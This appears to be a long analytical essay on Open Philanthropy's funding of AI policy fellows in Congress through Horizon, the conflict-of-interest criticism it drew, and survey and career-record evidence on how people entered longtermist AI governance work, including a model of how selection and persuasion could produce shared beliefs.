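In October 2023, while Congress was considering how to regulate AI, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks.

The placements in the Senate attracted the most attention. Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, was directing the Senate's work on AI with Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Each of those three senators working with Schumer had a fellow who worked on AI or a closely related subject. So did Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat on the Judiciary Committee who had recently proposed licensing AI developers. Blumenthal's fellow had come to Congress straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and the Departments of Homeland Security, Defense and State.

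Many of Politico's sources saw a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy, which had strong views about AI and links to AI companies, was paying people who might help write AI rules. It had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. Critics who spoke to Politico also feared that the fellows would draw attention to distant catastrophes and away from rules that would constrain technology companies immediately.

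Lazzaro described the influence as covert and compared it with corporate lobbying, on which Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft had spent nearly $69 million in 2022. "Covert" is too strong for a programme that had advertised for applicants and named its first fellows and their hosts on its funder's website. The comparison also favours the companies, which spent about 25 times as much as Horizon did in its first year. But fellows work in the senator's office and may prepare the senator for the meetings that lobbyists have to request.

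The same week, Matsakis reported in Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (2023) that several well-funded AI think tanks had appeared in the city in recent months, most of them linked to effective altruism. Some campaigned openly for limits on the development of advanced models. Horizon took no such positions, and this was its main defence against its critics.

### Paying for government staff

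Tim Stretton, who directs congressional oversight work at the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, made the bluntest charge of a conflict of interest. He objected that the AI industry was placing its own staff in Congress, where they might write the laws on AI.

This conflates two interests. An AI company gains financially from weak rules, or from rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Open Philanthropy is a foundation, and it mainly wanted governments to take certain risks seriously. But it had supported OpenAI, and one fellow came directly from that company, which gave people a reason to suspect a financial interest as well. Zwetsloot replied that former employees don't necessarily support their old companies, and that some become quite critical because of what they have seen there.

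He also said that the relationship with Open Philanthropy had been hands-off from the beginning. Horizon lets fellows and hosts decide what to work on, and its fundraising policy requires it to refuse money for the fellowship from donors who seem to want specific policy outcomes. This would rule out a donor who wanted votes for a licensing bill, but not one who believed that Washington needed more people thinking about advanced AI. Open Philanthropy could increase the number of such people without mentioning a bill.

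In the first round, a fellow who wanted a second term needed both the host and Open Philanthropy to agree, which gave the foundation more power than the phrase "hands-off" suggests. There is no sign that the foundation used this power to influence anyone's work, but a fellow who hoped to stay had some reason to please it. The move to an independent Horizon with several funders reduced this problem.

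Horizon's defenders can fairly point out that such arrangements are common. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) and TechCongress, a nonprofit that places technologists in Congress, had run similar fellowships for years, and Open Philanthropy named both as models. If only the taxpayer should pay congressional fellows, these programmes are improper too. The critics' stronger objection was to the funder. Open Philanthropy supplied the launch money, chose the two subjects, and had already decided that one of them might be among the most important problems in the world.

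### Choosing the fellows and their offices

Horizon says that it does not screen fellows for ideological alignment, and that fellows choose which hosts to approach. Politico's readers could easily have concluded instead that Open Philanthropy picked believers and sent them to the offices that mattered most.

Open Philanthropy's 2021 advertisement is the best evidence of whether the first class had to hold particular beliefs. The foundation described the programme as a way to help people "interested in our priority areas" get experience of policy work. Applicants had to have either an interest in how AI, biotechnology and similar technologies would affect society in the long term or relevant experience or expertise, so a specialist with no particular interest in the long term could qualify. They did not have to think that AI might cause a catastrophe, or that future generations mattered as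 much as the present one. But they had 200 words to explain their motives, and a candidate who shared the foundation's stated concerns would have found this easier. How much the reviewers cared about the answers is not public.

In an EA Forum discussion that Samin began, some effective altruists debated whether Horizon was "x-risk pilled", meaning convinced that existential risk is a top priority. One participant thought this was the wrong question, since Horizon did not claim to be. This person was confident that some fellows were convinced and others were not, and suggested that donors worried about existential risk should ask how far expertise in technology policy would lead to the results they wanted, since the connection might be weak or even negative. That Horizon's natural supporters were debating this suggests it was not selecting fellows strictly for belief.

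The first class of fellows included specialists in algorithmic fairness, which also suggests that Open Philanthropy did not want only people worried about extinction. It may still have favoured applicants who were comfortable with its outlook, but their previous jobs can't show that.

Open Philanthropy had limited control over placements, because fellows had to find their own hosts and any host, including Senator Heinrich, could refuse. Still, staff helped fellows identify "promising" offices and then introduced them to the people who did the hiring, which gave staff some influence over who talked to whom. An ambitious fellow interested in AI would have wanted to work for one of the senators leading on AI anyway, and those senators had the most use for a specialist. One would therefore expect the concentration that Politico found even without any steering.

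### A real shortage of specialists

Open Philanthropy cited figures showing that hosts wanted more fellows than the two older programmes supplied. TechCongress had received seven placement offers for each fellow it selected in 2020, and 100 offices had been interested in the 30 congressional fellows that AAAS had in 2019. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an evaluation for donors, reports that less than 1% of people with new AI doctorates go into government, where hiring is slow and the pay is much lower. Republicans and Democrats both complained about the lack of expertise, and Senator Ted Cruz thought Congress had no idea what it was doing on AI.

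The shortage persisted in late 2026. Irwin (2026) reported in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign Congress is...* that no member of the House of Representatives appeared to employ anyone who worked only on AI. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was about to become the first by hiring his own fellow. In other offices, staffers covered AI alongside other subjects, and committee staff provided most technical knowledge.

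This is a good reply to anyone who thinks Congress did not need the fellows, but it does little to reassure those who worry about their influence. If nobody else in an office understands AI, the fellow's view of which risks are serious will strongly influence the senator, who will have trouble telling a technical judgement from a personal priority. An office with five specialists would have much less to fear from one paid by a foundation. Zwetsloot himself thought that fellowships were no long-term solution and that the government needed its own permanent experts.

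### Catastrophic risks and present harms

The charge that long-term risks would crowd out present harms is the hardest to test. When the Chronicle put it to Zwetsloot, he replied that Horizon took no policy positions and let fellows and hosts set their own agenda. Elsewhere in the interview he mentioned fellows' work on auditing AI tools for equity and on technology infrastructure in Africa, and a fellow who helped run the government's programme of free COVID tests and masks. These examples show that fellows were free to work on immediate problems, but not how fellows in the most powerful offices spent their time.

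Politico established where the fellows worked and who paid them. This does not show that Congress would have passed stronger rules on bias or privacy without them. Congress had been slow to regulate technology companies long before 2022, and the release of ChatGPT gave senators plenty of other reasons to ask about advanced AI. Measuring the fellows' effect would require comparing the bills and hearings of offices that had a fellow with those of similar offices that did not.

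Also, attention to one kind of risk probably does not always reduce attention to the other. A licensing system like Blumenthal's could in principle cover both. But staff time is limited, and a month of a fellow's work on bioweapons leaves less time for facial recognition. The critics' worry was therefore reasonable, even though they could not point to a particular law that the fellows had displaced.

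### Growth to 2026

Horizon kept the three-stage format and expanded the programme. It placed 27 fellows in 2025, its biggest cohort up to then, according to its annual review, quoted in Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Between 2022 and early 2026 it placed more than 80 fellows, according to its job advertisement *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*.

Pay also rose. In 2023 most fellows had a base salary of $105,000 and junior fellows $70,000. Zwetsloot wanted the salary to be high enough not to put people off but low enough to discourage those who would never accept a government wage afterwards. For the 2027 cohort, Horizon offered fellows $130,000 and junior fellows $78,000, plus $17,000 towards benefits, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career*. It also created a senior level at $190,000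 or more for people with around 12 years' experience, and a separate AI Rapid Response Fellowship to get experienced professionals into executive branch offices quickly. Junior fellows could still go only to think tanks.

Most alumni have stayed in the field. Horizon had placed over 50 fellows when Founders Pledge evaluated it, and everyone who had finished was still working in policy or public service. By 2026, Horizon said over 90% of alumni had moved into full-time policy and government jobs, including jobs at think tanks.

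Horizon also chose these people partly because they wanted such careers. Founders Pledge interviewed only a few fellows, and although all of them said Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service, fellows have good reason to be grateful. Some, like Joseph Keller, who had already been an AAAS fellow at the National Science Foundation, would surely have found policy work without help. The programme probably made the most difference to people like Katz, who had technical careers and no obvious route into the Senate.

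### Criticism from the right

In 2023 the critics worried that Open Philanthropy's fellows would protect technology companies from regulation, but two years later conservatives accused the fellows of promoting it. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* looked at export controls on advanced chips, which many effective altruists support because they fear what China might do with powerful AI. It found two fellows whose profiles on Horizon's website mentioned work on the subject, one at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and one at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that administers the controls. Both received offers to stay in government.

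The newspaper also examined the office of Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana. While Banks was hosting a Horizon fellow, his office worked with the office of Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, to draft letters about Nvidia's dealings with China. In August 2025 Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. Senators later added it to their version of the annual defence bill. Banks's office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the legislation.

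The Examiner showed that a fellow had the opportunity to influence the bill, but not that the fellow did. National security hawks had their own reasons for wanting export controls, and a conservative senator was likely to be suspicious of China without an effective altruist's influence. The placements were also bipartisan. By the newspaper's count, nine fellows had gone to Republican congressional offices and six to Democratic ones, and the conservative Heritage Foundation had taken fellows too.

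Horizon replied that it took no policy positions, that its fellows and donors spanned the ideological spectrum, and that the host organisations directed the fellows' work. A person close to the institute told the newspaper that fellows held a wide range of views on export controls and effective altruism, and some had published essays against the more apocalyptic arguments about AI. Cause IQ lists Michael Kratsios, chief technology officer in Donald Trump's first administration, as a Horizon board member. All this makes it hard to see Horizon as an arm of one party, but doesn't answer Stretton's objection, which the Examiner repeated, because a fellow of any party can work on a policy that matters to the funder.

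The attacks soon widened from Horizon to the whole movement. In November 2025 David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, argued that a few rich donors had manufactured the public's distrust of the technology. He drew on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of groups calling for strict regulation and traced much of their money to people including Moskovitz (Fortune, 2025). *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused effective altruists of trying to strong-arm the military, and that his department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". That summer, Horizon had been advertising for its 2027 cohort and had listed Hegseth's department among the places where its alumni had found jobs.

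## What surveys and career records show about how people entered the field

80,000 Hours, the student groups and the fellowships each counted their own successes, so someone who had used all of them could appear in every count. In autumn 2020, Open Philanthropy instead asked people who were already doing longtermist work, or seemed likely to, what had led them to it.

### Who answered the 2020 survey

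Eli Rose ran the survey with Claire Zabel, who led the foundation's grantmaking for the effective altruist community. Rose explained in *Introduction & Takeaways* that they wanted to make better grants to support such people and increase their number.

Open Philanthropy chose the respondents by asking well-connected advisers it knew, in fields such as technical AI safety, biosecurity and community building, to recommend people whose careers looked especially valuable. As a rough test, an adviser had to be willing to give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to keep the person in the field. Candidates also had to know effective altruist ideas fairly well, or be close enough to someone in the community that a long, personal questionnaire wouldn't seem strange. Some advisers worked at organisations the survey asked about.

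Of the 242 people invited, 217 (about 90%) took part. Each could keep $200 or give it to charity in return for answering questions that probably took about three hours. The very high response rate makes the answers representative only of the people on the foundation's list.

That list covered all kinds of longtermist work. In *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*, Rose (2021) grouped respondents by the work they seemed likely to do. The groups included AI policy, technical AI research, policy on other long-term subjects, and a mixed group for work such as AI forecasting. About 15% of respondents had clear interests in two or more areas, and many were young and undecided. Rose published the results on influences for all respondents combined, so they don't show whether people in AI policy had arrived by a different route from biologists or community organisers.

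### How the survey measured influence

Respondents first described in their own words what had most increased the good they expected to do, and picked the four most important factors. Later they saw a list of 34 organisations, written works and discussion groups in and around effective altruism, and rated how much each had helped or hindered them. Open Philanthropy converted these ratings into "impact points". "Slightly helped" earned 1 point, "helped" 3 and "helped a lot" 10, and hindrances earned the same numbers with a minus sign. If someone gave two ratings, staff took the average, so "slightly hindered" and "helped" together made (−1 + 3) ÷ 2 = 1 point. An influence's score was its share of the total:

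net points for one influence ÷ net points for all influences

To produce weighted scores, staff multiplied each respondent's points by their best guess at the value of that person's career. Most of these weights were below 100, but a few were much larger, so the weighted scores depend more on the experiences of people whom the funder already rated highly. The points scale also reflected a choice to count one person whom a group had "helped a lot" as much as ten whom it had "slightly helped".

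Seven influences did well on nearly every measure: 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), local and university groups, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), and the writings of Nick Bostrom, Peter Singer and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Singer is a philosopher best known for his arguments about global poverty and animals, and Yudkowsky writes about rationality and the dangers of AI. Most of CEA's points came from its EA Global and EAGx conferences.

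No influence received more than 10% of the points, and the highest scorer had about forty times as many as the lowest. Before the survey, Rose and Zabel had thought it plausible that a few efforts had been over a hundred times as important as the rest. Conversations also mattered a great deal. When respondents could name individuals among their top factors, specific people received about 30% of the credit that went to people, organisations, written works and groups. This fits Brundage's 2017 advice that newcomers get to know researchers.

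The ranking depended on whether the foundation gave respondents a list. Student and local groups came first, or tied for first with 80,000 Hours, when respondents had no list, but fourth or seventh when they had one. Open Philanthropy itself came first or second with the list and only 13th or 15th without it. The foundation advised readers to mostly ignore its own position, partly because it had run the survey and could see who gave each answer. Many respondents may also have hoped for a grant from it one day.

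The 217 respondents, who were close to the effective altruism movement, gave 867 answers when asked for their top factors. Only 45 to 50% of these answers clearly related to effective altruism or neighbouring communities. The rest included a supportive family and an altruistic temperament. FHI ranked fifth among the named organisations, people, works and groups, but fewer than 16 respondents listed it among their top factors.

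### A few universities

The influence of student groups was highly concentrated. Of the 217 respondents, 155 had some contact with a local group, and together they mentioned 66 groups. Open Philanthropy calculated how the points were distributed.

| Groups | Share of unweighted points | Share of weighted points |
|---|---|---|
| All university groups | 64% | 76% |
| Groups at the top 15 universities | 56% | 61% |
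| Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard only | 44% | 53% |

These four universities had some of the oldest groups, while some other leading universities had none until 2016 or later. A fair number of respondents had founded or run the groups they credited, so part of the benefit came from organising. CEA only began to prioritise groups at its list of focus universities around the time of the survey, so the list did not cause the concentration. The concentration may have been one reason such a list seemed sensible.

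Open Philanthropy also found that 61% of respondents had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities, by an average of two published rankings. Many had come to Oxford, where FHI was based, for graduate work. But 44% had been undergraduates at a top-15 university, compared with roughly 15% of respondents to the 2019 survey of the whole effective altruism community. The difference could mean that elite graduates were more likely to go into longtermist work, or that the foundation and its advisers were more likely to know them. Both are probably true, but the survey can't show how much each contributed.

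Most respondents first heard of effective altruism as students. The median age at first contact was 20 and the mean was about 21, while 27% had heard of it by 18, according to Open Philanthropy. The median year of first contact was 2015. A friend, relative or other personal contact played some part in 36% of cases, but no single person had introduced more than two of the respondents. People then typically took two to four years to come to the advisers' attention, which for a typical respondent meant a year or two after leaving university, or during graduate study.

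On average, respondents thought 16 would have been the best age to hear about the ideas. Open Philanthropy took this as some support for reaching people at school, though Rose acknowledged that committed people may like to think they would always have been sympathetic.

### Why the 2020 results are hard to generalise

The survey's biggest problem is that the foundation looked for respondents who were familiar with effective altruist ideas or had friends in the community, and then asked them how important that community had been. Someone who had entered AI governance from an arms control institute and knew nobody in the movement would almost certainly not have been invited. The survey can therefore compare influences within the movement, such as student groups and books, but it can't show what share of the field came from the movement.

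Rose also acknowledged that the survey mostly recorded success stories, since people who had lost interest or found the community off-putting were unlikely to be on the list. Most of the influences it recorded had occurred between 2015 and 2018. That period matches the first years of AI governance well, but programmes that started later had little chance to appear. GovAI's first fellows, for example, came only in summer 2019.

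The respondents also had to judge what had influenced their own lives, which is hard. Rose closely compared the answers of a sample of 50 people. About 20% named one organisation, work or group as a top factor, then ranked a different one above it after seeing the list. They may have remembered something they had forgotten, or they may have answered the easier question of which organisations they liked.

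### Later surveys

The foundation repeated the survey in 2023 with 329 people. One question asked respondents to name their four main influences without a list. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a member of the team that ran both surveys, reports that 60% of them named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. University groups were the most common answer (25%), followed by 80,000 Hours (20%) and the EA Global and EAGx conferences (12%). Only 3% named FHI, which by then had been under a hiring freeze for three years.

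The 60% figure comes closest to estimating how many people the funded programmes influenced, but some respondents came through those programmes and knew that the funder was asking. The survey mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, and it covered work on global catastrophic risks in general. GovAI's fellowship does not appear in the published list of common answers, which includes programmes that only five people named. Either few respondents worked in governance, or those who did gave more credit to something earlier.

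80,000 Hours surveyed its users in 2022, advertising the survey through its newsletter, podcast and social media and emailing people it had advised or helped into jobs. Of the respondents, 61% had already heard of effective altruism when they discovered the charity. The same share said it had influenced their careers more than any other effective altruist resource, while 7% chose the Centre for Effective Altruism. When asked which problems were most pressing, 59% included AI safety and policy, 49% climate change, and 47% poverty and health.

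80,000 Hours reached these people largely through its own channels, so they were bound to rate it highly. It had also made every question optional. The more useful finding is that most users, like most of the people the charity coached, already knew about effective altruism, though a substantial minority may have first met the movement through its website or podcast. The survey did not record what users had thought before they found the charity, so we can't tell whether it changed the minds of the 59% who prioritised AI.

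The EA Survey is larger and open to anyone in the movement, with just over 2,000 respondents in 2020 and more than 3,500 in 2022. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, 39% of respondents said personal contacts were among the biggest influences on their ability to do good, 37% named the 80,000 Hours website and 26% named groups. In *EA Survey 2022*, Sleegers and Moss asked what had been important for getting involved in effective altruism. Respondents named 80,000 Hours most often (58%), then personal contact with effective altruists (44%) and groups (37%). Rethink Priorities found that about half had named 80,000 Hours in answer to the same question two years earlier.

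80,000 Hours leads partly because it refers people to the survey. In the 2024 round, 59% of respondents named the charity as important for getting involved. When the analysts excluded everyone it had referred, the share fell to 53%, but the charity still ranked first.

The four sets of results agree fairly well. 80,000 Hours, personal contacts and student groups come near the top both among people selected by a funder and among thousands of volunteers. But all the respondents had stayed in touch with the movement. The EA Survey also covers donors, animal advocates and people in ordinary jobs, so major influences on getting involved in the movement may not have been major influences on entering AI governance.

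### What the records of 647 fellows show

Career records avoid some of these problems because they don't rely on people's memories of what influenced them. Christopher Clay went through the LinkedIn profiles of 647 current and former fellows of nine AI safety and governance programmes to find out how many took more than one fellowship and how they moved between programmes. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) describes this as the largest dataset of its kind in the field.

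Of the nine, the four most relevant to governance are GovAI; ERA, a research fellowship in Cambridge; the Talos Network, which concentrates on placing people in policy jobs; and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank.

| Programme | Profiles | Took another fellowship | Had taken one before | Took one afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 647 | 21.5% | 12.4% | 11.1% |
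| GovAI | 118 | 20.3% | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 29.8% | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Talos | 62 | 32.3% | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| IAPS | 12 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0% |

Clay was surprised that so few fellows had taken an earlier fellowship, and concluded that the programmes mostly drew people from outside the usual circuit. About seven in eight GovAI fellows listed no earlier fellowship on their LinkedIn profiles, though Clay warned that people are less likely to list their more junior programmes there. This counts against the idea of a closed group passing from one programme to the next. It doesn't show that the fellows were new to effective altruism, since they could have spent years in a student group without taking a fellowship.

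Those who took several fellowships often stayed within governance. Clay counted direct moves in either direction and found 13 between GovAI and ERA, nine between GovAI and IAPS, and seven between GovAI and Talos. The counts are rough. The table shows only four IAPS fellows with a second fellowship, fewer than the nine moves to or from IAPS, perhaps because some people appear in the data under GovAI only. ERA seems to have served partly as preparation for other programmes, since its fellows were twice as likely to take another fellowship afterwards as to have taken one before.

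Clay's quick estimate was that around 80% of the alumni were still working in AI safety. This is above GovAI's own figure of about 60% in longer-term AI governance jobs after a year, but AI safety is a much broader category. Clay extracted some of the information with AI tools and made subjective judgements about which jobs qualified. The profiles probably cover only a third to a half of all alumni, and those who left for other fields, such as law, would have less reason to mention three months of AI research.

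The dataset also covers the earliest years poorly. It leaves out FHI's research scholars and the policy fellows in Washington, and most of the nine programmes began after the field had started to grow. It does not record how fellows first heard of AI governance, so it cannot distinguish a former student organiser from a civil servant who answered an advertisement.

### What would have happened anyway

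Neither surveys nor career records show what people would have done without the programmes. Clay called the answer to this counterfactual question the "Golden Egg" of research on fellowships.

Catherine Brewer, who went into AI governance, passed through nearly every stage of the recruitment pipeline. She found 80,000 Hours by searching the internet before university, joined Oxford's effective altruism group, took the ERA and GovAI fellowships, and then got a job at Open Philanthropy. She thought that having friends in Oxford who were already concerned about AI had made her take it seriously perhaps six months sooner, a much smaller effect than changing her career. Her colleague Julian Hazell gave much credit to the GovAI fellowship and a grant from the foundation, but thought he would probably have got into the field eventually without them. The article on capacity-building includes both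 accounts as evidence that such programmes work, and they are good evidence that the programmes got people into the field sooner.

Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, audited 17 talent programmes for better evidence, including BlueDot Impact, ERA, Talos and the Horizon fellowship, but not GovAI. None had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other control group. Only two gave the response rate of the survey behind their results. BlueDot claimed that 25% of its graduates found "impactful roles" within six months, but did not define the term or say how many graduates it had counted.

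To judge a programme's counterfactual effect, Thomas-Walters asked whether the fellow would have got the job without the programme, and whether the employer would otherwise have found someone equally good. If the answer to either question is yes, the programme has added little to the field. For example, if a think tank has two equally able applicants for one vacancy and hires the one who did a fellowship, the programme can truthfully report a placement, but the think tank would have produced the same output with the other applicant.

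About 30% of alumni of MATS, a fellowship mostly for technical researchers, said they would have taken part without any stipend. A programme that selects such keen people will have impressive results even if it teaches them nothing.

Thomas-Walters proposed comparing applicants who just got in with those who just missed. Programmes score their applicants, and a difference of a point or two near the cutoff probably reflects little difference in ability. If those just above the cutoff do much better later, the programme is a likely cause. This method, called regression discontinuity, needs many people close to the cutoff, so small programmes would have to pool their data. Her suggested main outcome was whether someone was working full time on AI safety 18 months after the decision, which researchers could often check from public profiles. They would still need the applicants' consent or another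 lawful basis for using their applications.

GovAI would be a good candidate for such a study because it rejects so many applicants. If 50% of those who narrowly missed a place had longer-term jobs in AI governance after a year, compared with 60% of fellows, the fellowship would have raised a fellow's chances by about 10 percentage points. If only 10% of them did, the gain would be about 50 points. Both figures for the rejected applicants are hypothetical, and nobody outside GovAI can say which is closer to the real one.

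Ryan Kidd, the director of MATS, replied that the programme's main goal was to get strong people into AI safety as fast as possible, not to be the deciding factor every time. This is a fair defence of its purpose, and speed matters more if advanced AI is only a few years away. But Thomas-Walters pointed out that speed can be measured too, by comparing how long fellows and narrowly rejected applicants took to find their first job in the field.

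80,000 Hours sent its 2022 user survey to people it had advised and to some of those it had turned down for advising, who could have served as a comparison group. The published summary combines all the respondents. Comparing the two groups would have been an imperfect test, because the charity advised the people it thought most promising, but it would have been better than asking only those it had helped.

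### How much of the early field came this way

Nobody seems to have published a census of how early AI governance researchers entered the field. A researcher making one would have to list everyone who worked on the subject in a given year, such as 2018, including people with no connection to effective altruism and people who soon left. They would then ask each person how they first came across the subject, what other job they could have taken at the time, and what they already believed about AI. With fewer than 100 people in the long-term part of the field, this would take a few months.

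There is no census of the field, so any estimate of the share of people who entered it through effective altruist organisations is a guess, and it depends heavily on how the field is defined. If Brundage was right that less than 10% of AI policy work was long-term, and few of the movement's recruits went into short-term work, these organisations can't have supplied more than about a tenth of all the people working on AI policy, even if every long-term researcher had come through them.

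The share who came in through effective altruism was much higher in long-term AI governance. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* gives its author's impression that, before 2023, many more of the people doing important work on AI safety had come in through effective altruism than had gone straight into the subject. The author had funded capacity-building work since 2021 and knew many of the people involved, but mainly those the foundation supported. Where people worked also doesn't show how they entered the field. Almost anyone at FHI or GovAI in 2018 would have known effective altruists, but some may have come from ordinary academic careers and met the movement through work. A plausible guess is that more than half of the people in early long-term AI governance came in through effective altruism, but the surveys depend too much on the movement's own contacts to confirm it.

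## How referrals, funding and selection could produce shared beliefs

Even if most early researchers in long-term AI governance came in through effective altruism, they did not necessarily pick up their beliefs there. A group can come to share a belief in four ways:

- Self-selection: people who already hold the belief are more likely to apply.
- Screening: programmes are more likely to choose applicants who hold it.
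- Persuasion: people adopt it after they join.
- Attrition: people who don't hold it are more likely to leave.

### What each process predicts

If self-selection mattered, applicants already held different beliefs from classmates with similar degrees and grades. An advertisement that argues for reducing existential risk, as FHI's did, can widen this difference. A programme could check for it by asking the same questions of its applicants and of students who had heard of the programme but not applied.

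Screening implies that believers were more likely to get in than equally able applicants who disagreed. To detect this, a researcher would need the beliefs and scores of all applicants, including those the programme rejected. A programme could also give two groups of assessors the same research proposals and show only one group the applicants' statements of motivation. If believers did better only with assessors who saw the statements, their beliefs probably helped them.

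Persuasion means that the same person gives different answers before and after joining. The change has to be larger than the change among similar people who did not join, since the release of ChatGPT probably made many people more worried about AI regardless of whether they joined. Even if the change is clear, people may have deferred to someone they trusted, as Banerjee suspected many students did, rather than weighed the arguments. Asking them to explain the best objection to their view would help distinguish the two.

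Attrition can shift a group's average opinion without anyone changing their mind. Evidence for this would be that people who left had disagreed more with the group when they arrived than people who stayed. Such evidence is hard to collect because leavers drop off mailing lists and stop answering surveys.

Statisticians who study social networks have the same difficulty. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) describes two students, Pat and Lee, who become friends because both have recently been injured, and whose weight then changes. The injuries explain both the friendship and the change in weight, though it may look as if one student influenced the other. The tendency of similar people to form ties is called homophily. Friends also share surroundings, which can affect them in the same way.

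*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) showed that researchers usually can't separate homophily from influence just by observing a network, unless they make strong assumptions about how influence works or assume they have measured all the traits that matter. Simple imitation can even create a misleading link between a lasting trait and a choice. For example, philosophy graduates might worry about AI more than law graduates only because they mostly know and copy other philosophers.

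### A numerical example

Suppose that 10% of graduates hold a certain belief, such as that preventing extinction outranks most other aims. The odds that a graduate holds it are 1 to 9. The graduates then go through three stages, perhaps a student group, a fellowship and a first job, and holders are r times as likely as others to pass each one. Every stage multiplies the odds by r:

final odds = (1/9) × r³

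Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 graduates hold the belief, and 40% of holders and 20% of the others pass each of three stages, so that r = 2. At the end, 64 holders and 72 others remain. The share of holders has risen from 10% to 47% without anyone changing their mind.

Suppose instead that there is no selection, and that a fifth of those who don't yet hold the belief are persuaded at each stage. After three stages, the share who don't hold it falls from 90% to 46% (0.9 × 0.8³), so 54% do.

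| | Start | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection only, r = 1.5 | 10% | 14% | 20% | 27% |
| Selection only, r = 2 | 10% | 18% | 31% | 47% |
| Selection only, r = 3 | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Persuasion only, a fifth each time | 10% | 28% | 42% | 54% |

Selection alone would also produce 54% if r were about 2.2. A mixture of selection and persuasion, with r = 1.5 and a tenth of the remaining non-holders persuaded at each stage, would produce 53%. Someone who found that about half the field held the belief could not tell from that figure which process had produced it.

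The ratio r combines self-selection, screening and attrition. If holders are 26% more likely to apply, 26% more likely to get in and 26% more likely to stay, r is 2. Few assessors would notice a 26% difference in their own decisions.

When persuasion alone raised the share of believers, 44 of every 100 people at the end had changed their minds since they started, compared with none when selection alone raised it. This difference affects how much their agreement is worth as evidence. If selection alone raised the share from 10% to 47%, the higher figure gives an outsider no more reason to accept the belief than the original 10% did, whereas agreement is some evidence for the belief if people changed their minds after hearing good arguments on both sides.

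The model assumes that people either hold the belief or don't, that r is the same at each stage, that everyone goes through all three stages, and that nobody loses the belief along the way. It also leaves out other traits, such as a degree in philosophy, that might affect both the belief and the chance of success. In practice, most GovAI fellows listed no earlier fellowship, and someone who skips a stage misses its effect. The 10% and the values of r are invented, and nobody seems to have measured them for AI governance.

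Selection builds up like this only if the stages favour the same people. Suppose that people who hold the belief are twice as likely to pass the first and third stages but only half as likely to pass the second, perhaps because a university department dislikes the idea. Their final share is then 18%, not 47%. The effect of selection therefore depends on whether the organisations at different stages had independent preferences.

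### The same funder at each stage

Open Philanthropy funded nearly every stage. The totals in this table come from adding up the grants in its own published lists.

| Recipient | Total | Period | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | $39.4 million | 2017–2025 | $1.1 million in May 2017, $4.8 million in 2019 |
| Centre for Effective Altruism | $107.8 million | 2017–2024 | $2.5 million in March 2017, $26 million in 2022 |
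| Future of Humanity Institute | $20.4 million | From 2016 | $2.0 million in March 2017, $12.3 million in July 2018 |
| GovAI | $13.0 million | 2020–2025 | $450,000 in May 2020, $3.0 million in May 2023 |

These grants total about $181 million, but more than half of the money dates from 2022 or later, when many of the first researchers already had jobs. Much of the money also had no special connection with AI governance. Open Philanthropy's grants to CEA include $5.3 million for a biosecurity office and $8.9 million for a shared workspace in Harvard Square.

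The earlier sums were still large for such a small field. By the end of 2020, Open Philanthropy had given 80,000 Hours $9.9 million. Open Philanthropy said the biggest parts of its 2018 award to FHI were for Cotton-Barratt's training programme, biosecurity research and the AI governance group. It later gave FHI another $4.7 million for its research scholars and $939,000 for doctoral places.

Some grants linked the stages directly. Good Ventures' *Centre for the Governance of AI* records that in December 2021 Open Philanthropy gave GovAI $2.5 million over two years, through CEA, partly to "develop a talent pipeline". CEA had also received $38,350 to support Ord's *The Precipice*, which Swarthmore's students read in their week on existential risk.

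The foundation also paid individuals. Open Philanthropy's *Early-Career Funding for Improving the Long-Term Future* lists about $1.8 million awarded in February 2021 for work and study over two years. A year later, the foundation awarded another $4.8 million on the same terms. Good Ventures' *Support for Career Development and Transitions* lists $7.5 million in grants between 2022 and 2025 for people changing or developing their careers. A student could therefore meet a paid organiser, get career advice, win a scholarship for a master's degree and take a fellowship at GovAI, with Open Philanthropy paying at each step.

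### What the funder looked for

Open Philanthropy's explanations of its early grants show that it valued agreement with effective altruism. Nick Beckstead, who investigated the March 2017 grant to FHI, counted breadth, philosophical sophistication and the researchers' "values aligned with effective altruism" among the institute's strengths (Open Philanthropy, 2017). *Centre for Effective Altruism* (Open Philanthropy, 2017) described CEA's leaders as "fairly value-aligned" with the foundation on the goal of helping the movement grow.

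The criteria for funding individuals were more explicit. Open Philanthropy's *Career development and transition funding* states that the foundation was particularly interested in people who had "deeply engaged" with questions about global catastrophic risk or the long-term future, and who had the skills to contribute. Applicants had to explain how their chosen career could reduce such risks or otherwise improve the long-term future. The foundation referred them to a list by 80,000 Hours for examples of promising careers.

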